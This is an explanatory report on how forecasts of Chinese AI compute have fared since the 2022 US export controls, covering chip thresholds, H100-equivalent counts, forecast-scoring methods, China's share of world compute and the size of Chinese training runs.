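# How forecasts of Chinese AI compute after the 2022 export controls have fared

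## What did the controls forbid, and how can a forecast about compute be scored?

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has restricted China's access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later. Many analysts expected Chinese AI developers to fall far behind for lack of computing power, or compute. Others warned that the controls would backfire by giving China a reason to build a chip industry that no foreign government could cut off. Events have since tested both predictions, but the results need careful interpretation because "Chinese compute" can mean several different quantities, and companies publish almost none of them.

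Training an AI model means adjusting the very large set of numbers that make it up until it performs well. Most of this work is matrix multiplication. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for video games, became the standard hardware for AI because they carry out huge numbers of these multiplications in parallel, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper cites estimates that the computing demand of large models doubles every six to ten months.

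Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is a single arithmetic step:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

In 100 days, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer with only 1,000 of the same chips would need 1,000 days, nearly three years, for the same run. The controls rely on this arithmetic, because a developer with fewer or slower chips must train smaller models or wait longer unless it gets more out of each operation.

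### The October 2022 rule

The controls began with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on October 7, 2022 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports. The rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. BIS takes the processing speed from the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

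CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an early analysis from a Washington think tank, explains why the rule set both conditions. Engineers train large models in data centers by wiring together thousands of chips with very fast links. A game console chip may be fast at arithmetic but works alone, and BIS wanted to leave that trade open. Requiring both conditions left an obvious loophole, since a manufacturer could slow the links, leave the arithmetic speed unchanged and go on selling.

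Exporters needed a license for chips above the threshold, and BIS announced that it would presume denial. CSIS said the license requirement was in practice a ban. BIS also claimed authority over chips that foreign factories make with US technology or software, which covers almost the whole advanced chip industry.

Beyond finished chips, the rule restricted the tools for making advanced logic chips (roughly, those at the 16-nanometer generation or better), working memory at 18 nanometers or better, and storage memory with 128 or more layers. It also restricted the parts Chinese toolmakers would need to build such equipment themselves, and it barred US citizens, residents and companies from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license. According to Sheehan (2022), in *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, that last provision immediately led US toolmakers to stop servicing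 machines in Chinese factories, and many of those machines need maintenance every couple of days. Limits on chip sales affect what China can buy now, while limits on tools, parts and staff affect what it can make later, so a forecaster could easily be right about one effect and wrong about the other.

### The October 2023 revision and the chips on either side of it

Nvidia, the US company that then dominated the Chinese market for AI chips, got around the controls by selling China the A800 and H800. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe these chips as basically identical to the banned A100 and H100 except for slower links and, in the H800, weaker 64-bit arithmetic, which matters more for scientific computing than for AI. BIS concluded that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

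The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023, and dropped the link-speed condition. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, analyzed the new thresholds. A data-center chip now needed a full license if its processing score was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a "performance density" of 5.92 or more. Performance density is the score divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimeters.

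Two hypothetical chips that both score 4,000, below the main limit, can face different rules because of their density. The one with 600 square millimeters of silicon has a density of 6.7 and needs a full license. The one with 800 has a density of 5.0 and falls into a lower tier, where an exporter to China applies for an expedited license. CSET infers that officials feared bulk purchases of chips just under the old limit, and used density to restrict the modern ones without also restricting old or consumer models.

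BIS also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, and to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world. It did not prohibit Chinese firms from renting restricted chips in other companies' data centers, though it wrote that it was concerned that they might.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives the sale dates and uses data from the research institute Epoch AI to estimate how many chips Chinese customers bought.

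| Nvidia chip | Legal sale to China | Estimated number sold to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 |
| H100 | None: released in 2022, barred that October | None legally |
| A800 | After October 2022, until October 2023 | 121,000 |
| H800 | After October 2022, until October 2023 | 116,000 |
| H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 |

Washington changed the rules several more times, and in December 2025 it agreed to sales of the much stronger H200. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured how restrictive each version was by comparing Nvidia's best chip of 2025, the B300, with the best chip that exporters could have sent to China under that version. The B300 is 3.54 times as powerful as the best chip allowed under the 2022 thresholds, and 23.6 times as powerful as the best allowed under those of early 2025, which match the 2023 thresholds on performance and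 density. These ratios compare individual chips rather than countries' total compute. A customer with money can partly make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, and Chinese customers appear to have done so with one and a half million H20s.

### H100-equivalents

Adding up different chips, such as A100s and H20s, requires a common unit. Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent (H100e). It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

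An H20, by contrast, counts for less than one H100. ChinaTalk, which uses the same method, equates 1,495,352 H20s with 223,658 H100e, and 223,658 ÷ 1,495,352 ≈ 0.15, so it takes between six and seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100. H20s make up more than three quarters of the chips in the table but only about half of their combined arithmetic, so counting chips would be badly misleading.

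The H100e unit measures some kinds of work poorly, and the H20 is the best example. When a trained model answers a user, which the industry calls inference, the chip must repeatedly read the model's numbers from memory, and the speed of that reading often limits the work more than arithmetic does. Nvidia gave the H20 weak arithmetic but very fast memory. ChinaTalk judges it arguably more powerful than an H100 for inference, although it counts as only 0.15 H100e. A figure in H100e is therefore a better measure of how much training China's H20s could do than of how many users they could serve. The same problem affects world totals. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. Epoch AI now has a separate index for inference that includes memory and the links between chips.

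H100e also leaves out those links. In ChinaTalk's figures, an A800 converts at the same rate as an A100 (0.32) and an H800 counts as one full H100, so the conversion doesn't reflect the handicap that the 2022 rule forced on these chips.

H100e also leaves out software and reliability. Most AI programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software system, and those who leave it have to re-solve hard problems that CUDA already solves for free. Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, so some of that hardware may perform below its specification. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese-made chips reach their advertised speeds. Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have worn out, though it expects the effect to be small while sales grow so fast. H100e probably understates the usefulness of China's H20s and overstates that of its smuggled and domestically made chips.

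### Five things a forecast can be about

The *stock* of compute is everything a country holds at a given date, and the *flow* is what it makes or acquires in a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold per year, and that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the stock. A forecaster who gets the growth of the flow wrong will therefore soon be wrong about the stock too.

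The *largest training run* depends on how many chips one developer can bring together and for how long. A country can own many chips and still have no very large run if dozens of companies share them or if most of them are running models for users. The *capability* of the models depends on training compute, data and the quality of the methods. It is often measured by the capability lag, the time a Chinese model takes to match a level that a US model has already reached. The *chips China makes itself* are part of the flow, and the limits on tools, parts and staff targeted their production.

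Suppose that in 2022 an analyst made five predictions about an invented country, all for 2025.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 500,000 H100e | 520,000 H100e | 1.04 |
| Flow during 2025 | 100,000 H100e | 260,000 H100e | 2.6 |
| Largest training run | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.25 |
| Capability lag | 24 months | 8 months | 0.33 |
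| Chips made at home in 2025 | 80,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e | 0.5 |

The analyst's forecast of the stock at the end of 2025 was only 20,000 H100e too low, but only because two errors almost cancelled. The forecast implied a stock of 400,000 H100e at the start of the year, 140,000 more than the country's actual 260,000, and then underestimated the year's flow by 160,000. If both flows continue for another year, the forecast stock will be 600,000 and the real one 780,000. The largest training run was only a quarter of the predicted size because rival companies had split the chips, yet the country's models trailed by eight months instead of the predicted 24. Someone could therefore accurately cite the stock to praise the forecast or the lag to criticize it.

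### Scoring rules

The last column of that table scores forecasts of quantities by their error factor, which is the outcome divided by the forecast. A factor of 1 is perfect, and 4 means that the outcome was four times the forecast. A ratio suits quantities that multiply from year to year, because a miss of 100,000 H100e may be enormous in 2022 and trivial in 2026. A factor of 0.25 is as bad a miss as a factor of 4, in the opposite direction, so a plain average can mislead. The plain average of 4 and 0.25 is about 2.1, which suggests a habit of guessing too low, even though the two errors balance (their geometric mean is 1).

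Some forecasters also state a range. Someone who gives a 90% interval of 200,000 to 900,000 H100e thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value lies inside it. The invented outcome of 520,000 does, but a single hit is little evidence of good calibration. Over many such intervals, about nine in ten should contain the outcome, and if only half do, the forecaster was overconfident. Width also matters, because an interval from ten thousand to a hundred million would almost never miss but would be too wide to be useful.

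For probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score, after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gave an 80% probability that the invented country would complete no training run above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025, and a 30% probability of a capability lag of more than 12 months. The largest run stayed below 10^25 FLOP, so the first forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The lag was eight months, so the second scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. The forecaster's overall score is the average, 0.065. Someone who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25.

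Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes in 80% and says so can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Saying 100% instead gives a worse expected score of 0.20, because the one miss in five then scores 1 rather than 0.64.

### From words to a testable claim

Most predictions about the controls didn't include numbers. Sheehan's, from late October 2022, is typical, though more careful than many. He wrote that over the next one to three years the rules were likely to have a "truly devastating impact" on China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them, and that Chinese industry would likely have to go back to using less advanced chips.

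Testing the second statement requires a date, a quantity, a threshold and a source for the outcome. The period runs from October 2023 to October 2025. A reasonable quantity is the arithmetic performance of the best Nvidia data-center chip that Chinese firms could legally import, and the threshold is that of the A100, the best chip they could buy before the rule. By that measure Sheehan was right. The H20 has less than half the arithmetic performance of an A100, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the thresholds of early 2025 held exports to a level that Nvidia's chips had passed in 2020. If the statement covers every chip that Chinese firms managed to use, he was wrong, because smugglers were bringing in H100s and better chips. A fair score has to report both results when the wording allows both readings.

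In a forecast, "likely" means more than an even chance, with no exact probability. Such a forecast can be marked right or wrong, but a Brier score would require a probability that the forecaster never gave. Statements of purpose can't be scored because they are not forecasts. CSIS's phrase "strangling with an intent to kill", for example, described what Washington wanted. Claims about how much compute China would have had without the controls can't be scored either, because nobody can observe what would have happened, so scoring forecasts doesn't settle whether the policy worked.

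Most outcomes are themselves estimates, because chip companies rarely disclose exact sales. Epoch AI's 90% intervals mostly extend about 1.5-fold in either direction from the central figure, so a forecast with an error factor between roughly 0.67 and 1.5 may have been correct. Estimates of smuggled chips are much less certain, even for smuggling that has already happened. News of a single criminal case led ChinaTalk to raise its central estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

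A forecast's score also depends on what counts as China's compute. ChinaTalk includes chips that Chinese firms use remotely in other countries, whereas a tally of chips inside China leaves them out. ChinaTalk took its figures for legal sales and Huawei's chips from Epoch AI, so agreement between the two sources on those figures doesn't confirm either one.

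## How far was China expected to fall behind in total AI compute, and how far has it fallen?

China has far more AI compute today than when the controls began, but probably a much smaller share of the world's total. Estimates of that share for 2025 range from about 5% to 15%, depending mainly on whether they count smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms use abroad.

### What the forecasters predicted

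Gregory Allen's CSIS analysis is mostly about what the US government wanted. He described four "chokeholds", on AI chips, chip design software, chipmaking equipment, and the components of that equipment. He read the first as an attempt to strangle the Chinese AI industry, which is a claim about US intent rather than a forecast.

His own predictions were narrower, and he never estimated how much compute China would have. He understood that Washington meant to hold its performance thresholds constant, and he expected the gap between the chips China could buy and the best in the world to grow as the technology advanced. He accepted the critics' reasoning that a ban on chip sales alone would badly hurt Chinese data center companies in the short term and help Chinese chip designers later. He argued that the limits on software and tools were there to prevent that later benefit. He called the rules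 a devastating blow to China's makers of advanced chips, and he expected Chinese organizations to invest heavily in evading them.

Sheehan, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expected the "truly devastating" effect within one to three years of the controls, as Chinese stockpiles ran down. Four to ten years after the controls, from October 2026 to October 2032, he expected the effects to remain deep but thought China would probably begin to find other suppliers of chipmaking tools and their components. He thought this would come less from Chinese inventors than from foreign companies redesigning their products to remove the American parts that put them under US rules. He cited the satellite industry as a precedent. The US share of satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% a decade later, after Washington restricted US satellite exports.

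Sheehan called the effects over the whole decade deeply uncertain. Chinese toolmakers, factories and chip designers might not survive the first few years, but if they did, having to work with one another might leave them strong and free of US controls. He and other analysts had warned of that risk before the rules came out.

In July 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said the gap in AI capability between the US and China should widen if technical trends held and the controls increasingly hindered China (CNAS, 2025). It also warned that smuggling was eroding the US lead. The forecast is about how good the models are and gives compute as the reason, so its premise about compute and its conclusion about capability need to be scored separately.

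### China's share of the largest AI computers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) draws on public reports of about 500 large AI systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025. It includes a system only if it stood on a single campus and, when it opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. China's share of the combined performance rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022. By March 2025 it had fallen to about 15%, compared with about 75% for the United States.

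China's share fell from 40% to 15% in three years, but this may overstate the effect of the controls because the 40% figure is uncertain. The researchers who compiled the figures were unsure whether the peak was real or came from gaps in their data. Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese scientific supercomputer, probably contributed to the peak. It led their list of the world's largest AI systems in June 2021 with performance equivalent to only about 6,000 H100s, and they questioned whether to count its processors as AI chips. When the largest system was that small, a single machine could shift a country's share by many percentage points. Measured from 2019 instead of 2022, China's share fell by only about five points.

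Pilz and colleagues also estimate that their sample covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They found about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China, but they also missed much American capacity, including more than 96% of Google's in-house chips. Their best evidence that the omissions roughly balance is a comparison with an outside estimate of all 16-bit compute in China, which implies that they covered the same 10% to 20% of the country's total throughout 2020 to 2024. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data through July 2025, more cautiously treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

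The size of the US lead also depends on the number format used to compare chips. The US share of 75% and the Chinese share of 15% are based on 16-bit speeds and imply a lead of five to one. Pilz and colleagues put the same systems at 850,000 H100e for the United States and 110,000 for China, a lead of nearly eight to one. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but many of the chips in the Chinese systems apparently gain less, so China's position looks weaker in H100e.

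### China's share of all AI chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) starts from estimated sales of the leading chips, which avoids the need to find each data center. It divides the chips among owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and data on large sites. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, a share that had fallen over time. Google alone owned about 25%, or roughly 5 million H100e, which implies a world total of about 20 million.

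The 5% covers only the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought. It leaves out smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Rental complicates the American figures too, because most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

In 2026, ChinaTalk tried to count all the compute Chinese firms could use and got 2.8 million H100e, also out of about 20 million, or 14%. Its figures by channel account for most of the difference between 5% and 14%.

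| Chips counted | H100e added | Running total | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports from Nvidia and AMD | 463,000 | 463,000 | 2.3% |
| Huawei's chips | 701,000 | 1,164,000 | 5.8% |
| Other Chinese designers' chips | 203,000 | 1,367,000 | 6.8% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 1,819,000 | 9.1% |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 2,845,000 | 14.2% |

The estimates in the first two rows measure the same thing as Epoch AI's ownership estimate and rely largely on its data, so the results are nearly the same. The larger differences come from definitions. China's share is between 5% and 7% counting only chips that Chinese companies legally own, about 9% counting all chips inside China, and about 14% counting all chips that Chinese developers can use. The last share overlaps with other countries' shares because, for example, a chip that ByteDance rents from Oracle in Malaysia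 also belongs to Oracle.

ChinaTalk gives a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, or 9% to 24% of the world total. Those limits are almost exactly the sums of the low ends (1.75 million) and the high ends (4.8 million) of its estimates for legal imports, domestic chips, smuggling and remote access. The true total would be near either limit only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction, so if their errors are independent, a true 90% interval would be narrower. But the ranges for smuggling and remote access rest on simulations with many assumed inputs, and ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

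A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also got about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk reports that the two analysts compared notes only after finishing. The match is mildly reassuring, although two estimates this uncertain could easily have agreed by luck.

Epoch AI's later work supports a figure near 10% for chips physically in China. In April 2026, its median estimate of the compute smuggled into China through 2025 was 660,000 H100e, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million H100e, or 10% of the world's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the newest estimate, uses customs records and domestic production data. It estimates that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72% in the United States. This share for China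 is about twice the ownership estimate, possibly because customs records can include some smuggled goods that company accounts miss. For example, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

### Do China's official figures agree?

Chinese officials publish numbers that look much larger. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaFLOPS, or 1,590 exaFLOPS, at the end of 2025. One exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. The consultancy Trivium China (2026) reported in May 2026 that Inner Mongolia had 277 exaFLOPS, about 17% of the national total, which implies a similar total of about 1,630 exaFLOPS.

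The reader's comment doesn't give a number format, so its figure has no definite meaning. Official Chinese statistics have used at least two formats. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites 788 exaFLOPS in June 2025 from a Chinese computing conference, measured on 16-bit numbers. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, cites a national target of 300 exaFLOPS for 2025, measured on 32-bit numbers and covering all kinds of computing. Because chips are much slower on 32-bit numbers, the two totals aren't comparable, and neither is evidence that China beat its target.

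The 16-bit reading is the more likely one for the 1,590, since it matches the format of the AI figure six months earlier. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

1,590 × 10^18 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The official figure is about 12% lower than ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million, which includes smuggled chips but not remote access. It is higher than ChinaTalk's count without smuggled chips, which is 1.4 million.

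The official total may not match ChinaTalk's figure as closely as it seems to. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so if officials counted 8-bit operations, their figure comes to 0.8 million H100e. The 16-bit conversion also assumes that every Chinese chip doubles its speed at 8 bits. If the whole country had the same mix of chips as the Chinese systems that Pilz and colleagues found, 1,590 exaFLOPS would be about 0.9 million H100e. The official total is therefore probably between half of ChinaTalk's figure and nearly all of it. Even by the highest of these conversions, China has only about 8% of the world's AI compute.

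The official series also rises suspiciously fast. It doubled between June and December 2025. The market research firm IDC, in a projection that Tao cites, had expected 1,037 exaFLOPS by the end of the year. If both figures use the same number format, IDC's projection was too low by a factor of 1.5 after only a few months. China may have added chips that quickly, but a wider definition of AI compute or more complete reporting by the provinces would produce the same jump.

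Some of the confusion comes from using electricity to measure AI capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centers and found over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. China has more than 40% as much as the United States by that measure, but only about a seventh as much when measured by AI chips acquired since 2022 (10 ÷ 72). Data centers that host websites and company records also use power, and a Chinese site may get less AI compute from the same electricity because its chips are less efficient.

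### The gap at a single site

National totals depend on sales estimates and guesses about smuggling, whereas individual data centers can be seen in satellite images. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites. They identified the cooling units on and around each building in satellite images, estimated how much heat those units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They then assumed that each building was filled with the chips Huawei had been selling about four months before it opened.

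Cottier and Bye excluded one zone of the campus because its buildings had too few cooling towers for AI servers. That left four buildings with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Blurred fan blades in the images, a sign that the fans were turning, helped show that three of the four were running. They estimate that those three hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100e in all (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000).

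The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger, which implies about 1.1 million H100e. That one site in November 2026 therefore had about as much compute as all the chips in Epoch AI's ownership estimate for China at the end of 2025.

Another campus in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may own and use, is larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that it has 123,000 H100e, about 11% of Colossus 2. The two campuses together have an estimated 204,000 H100e. That is plausible given Inner Mongolia's official figure of 277 exaFLOPS, which equals about 280,000 H100e if it refers to 16-bit operations.

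Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the land clearing at the campus to October 2023 and the first working building, with 19,000 H100e, to June 2025. The campus reached 41,000 H100e in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to bring it to 104,000 in late December 2026 and the next one to open in early 2028.

US companies have meanwhile built AI compute faster than the earlier trend implied. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated from 2025 that the world's leading system would have about 500,000 H100e in June 2026 and 1 million in June 2027. Colossus 2 passed 1 million at least seven months early. The comparison is rough because Pilz and colleagues used a 16-bit version of the unit, but part of China's relative decline clearly comes from how fast US companies have been building.

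### More compute and a smaller share

In 2021 the leading machine on Pilz and colleagues' list was Chinese and had about as much compute as 6,000 H100s. China's largest known site now has about 20 times as much compute as that machine. The world's largest has nearly 190 times as much, so China has fallen far behind over those five years despite its growth.

Purchases show the same growth. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers legally bought A100s and AMD's equivalent totaling about 63,000 H100e before the October 2022 rule. After it, they legally bought export-compliant chips totaling about 400,000 H100e, more than six times as much. With domestic and smuggled chips, the compute inside China comes to 1.8 million H100e, almost 30 times the pre-rule purchases. Counting chips older than the A100 would raise the starting figure somewhat, though each adds little in H100e.

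China's share can fall during growth like this because the rest of the world is growing faster. If China's purchases doubled every year while world sales kept growing 2.5-fold annually, the rate Epoch AI finds, China's share of new compute would shrink by a fifth each year (2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8). After three years, China would be buying eight times as much compute as at the start, but its share would have fallen by about half.

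Allen's forecast of a widening gap in chip performance was right until the end of 2025. The gap grew more than it would have under constant thresholds, because Washington tightened them in 2023. In December 2025 it reversed part of the effect by allowing sales of the H200. The short-term harm to data center companies that he considered likely is harder to see in the totals, since legal purchases rose. China's AI industry has not been strangled, which was the goal he attributed to Washington, since its compute has grown nearly 30-fold.

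Sheehan's forecast for the first three years was partly right. China lost legal access to the best chips and its share of the world's compute fell, so "devastating" is a defensible description of its relative position. But if he meant that Chinese firms would have less compute than before, or hardly any more, he was wrong by a wide margin, partly because the rule he was writing about left the A800 and H800 on sale for a year. Those two chips supplied about 155,000 H100e, more than twice what China had bought before the controls.

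His forecast of alternative supplies covers tools and components, and its window opened only in October 2026, so it is too early to score. China found another source of finished chips sooner. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speeds, after Washington tightened controls on the H20. This supports the critics who said that a ban would send Nvidia's Chinese revenue to domestic designers. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the controls would leave China better supplied relative to the United States, because China's share of the world's compute was still falling. Sheehan's statement that the decade was deeply uncertain earns no credit because no outcome could prove it wrong.

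CNAS made its forecast only 17 months ago. Its premise about compute held at first, since China's share was still declining at the end of 2025, but the H200 decision has since weakened the controls on which the forecast depended. CNAS also predicted a widening gap in capability, which a widening gap in compute doesn't guarantee. Pilz and colleagues made a more cautious forecast in 2025, that the United States would probably keep its lead in AI supercomputers for at least another six years. That forecast looks likely to hold so far, since the United States leads by about seven to one in the chips acquired since 2022.

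US companies have greatly increased their spending on AI data centers since 2022, so China's share of total AI compute would probably have fallen somewhat even if Nvidia could still sell there freely.

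## How large were Chinese training runs expected to become, and how large are they?

Within weeks of the October 2022 rule, a forecast was circulating online that Chinese AI research would stagnate at its existing scale, which the forecaster put at the level of Chinchilla. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind, Alphabet's London AI laboratory, published in March 2022. The forecast included no compute figure, but Chinchilla's training compute is easy to calculate.

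A language model learns by reading text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

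DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Chinese developers exceeded that ceiling within 13 months. In November 2023 Alibaba released Qwen-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. By April 2026 DeepSeek had trained a model with about 16 times Chinchilla's compute, so the forecast was too low by a factor of at least 16. The forecast may have been meant to describe China's position relative to the United States, which did get worse, but "stagnate" refers to the size of China's own runs.

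The forecast also overestimated where China stood in 2022. GLM-130B, a Chinese model from that August, has 130 billion parameters but was trained on only 400 billion tokens. That took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half of Chinchilla's total. One estimate at the time put another Chinese model, CodeGeeX, as high as 10^24 FLOP by multiplying the rated speed of its 1,536 Huawei chips by a month of running time. CodeGeeX's 13 billion parameters and 850 billion training tokens imply only 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Chips run well below their rated speed during training, so parameter and token counts give a better estimate when a developer publishes them.

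### What the developers have disclosed

Most of the largest recent Chinese models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many blocks of parameters but use only a few of them for each token. The formula should count only these active parameters. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, gives 1 trillion parameters in total, 32 billion active ones and 15.5 trillion training tokens. The active parameters imply 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give 9.3 × 10^25, which is 31 times too high.

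DeepSeek gives 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens for V4-Pro, which NVIDIA (2026) dates to April 23, 2026. *DeepSeek V4*, a set of technical notes on the model, puts the tokens at 33 trillion. These figures imply that pre-training, when the model reads its text, took between 9.4 and 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That excludes the later stage in which developers teach the model to reason and follow instructions. According to the same notes, this stage took more than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for V4's predecessor and was probably of similar scale for V4. Adding a tenth would lift V4-Pro just past 10^25 FLOP, so whether it passed that level depends on whether the later stage counts as training.

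In July 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot's model card lists 104 billion as active, more than twice as many as in V4-Pro. The announcement gave no token count. If K3 was trained on about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than K2, its training compute reached 10^25 FLOP. At 32 trillion, the number used for V4-Pro, it would have been 2.0 × 10^25. Reaching 10^26 would have required 160 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as K2, so K3 almost certainly fell well short.

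The table sets these models beside leading US ones.

| Release | Model | Country | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | PaLM | US | 2.5 × 10^24 | Published parameters and tokens |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | China | 3.1 × 10^23 | Published parameters and tokens |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | US | 2.1 × 10^25 | Outside estimate |
| November 2023 | Qwen-72B | China | 1.3 × 10^24 | Published parameters and tokens |
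| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | US | 3.8 × 10^25 | Published parameters and tokens |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | China | 7.8 × 10^24 | Published parameters and tokens |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | China | 3.3 × 10^24 | Published parameters and tokens |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | China | 3.0 × 10^24 | Published parameters and tokens |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | US | 5 × 10^26 | Outside estimate |
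| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 9.4 to 9.7 × 10^24 | Published parameters and tokens |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | China | 2.0 × 10^25 | Assumes 32 trillion tokens |

The Chinese rows over-represent companies that publish their figures, so some of the largest Chinese runs may be missing. Alibaba said that Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, had more than a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but it did not say how many parameters were active. Training used more than 10^25 FLOP if at least 46 billion were active. Outside estimates put a few closed models from 2024, including ByteDance's Doubao-pro, above 10^25 FLOP, but they rest on unofficial parameter counts or on inference from test scores.

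Epoch AI estimated the compute of 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their test scores, and calls those figures more speculative than the rest. The method is especially risky for Chinese models. If a developer gets unusually good results from each operation, an estimate based on test scores will overstate the compute it used. Moonshot says that K3's design is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's in turning compute into capability.

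US developers passed 10^24 FLOP by April 2022 and 10^25 with GPT-4 in March 2023. The first model above 10^26 was probably Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Chinese developers passed 10^24 by November 2023. They passed 10^25 in 2024 if the estimates for closed models are right, and otherwise probably in the spring or summer of 2026. No public evidence points to a Chinese run above 10^26.

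### Growth since 2021

In January 2025 Epoch AI fitted trends to the training compute of the ten largest models at each date, inside and outside China. Since late 2021 compute had grown 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold elsewhere. When only the largest model was used, the growth rates were 3.1-fold and 4.2-fold. Chinese developers would need about two years to reach the level the rest of the world had already reached, or a year and a half under a different fit that allowed a sudden jump in the Chinese trend.

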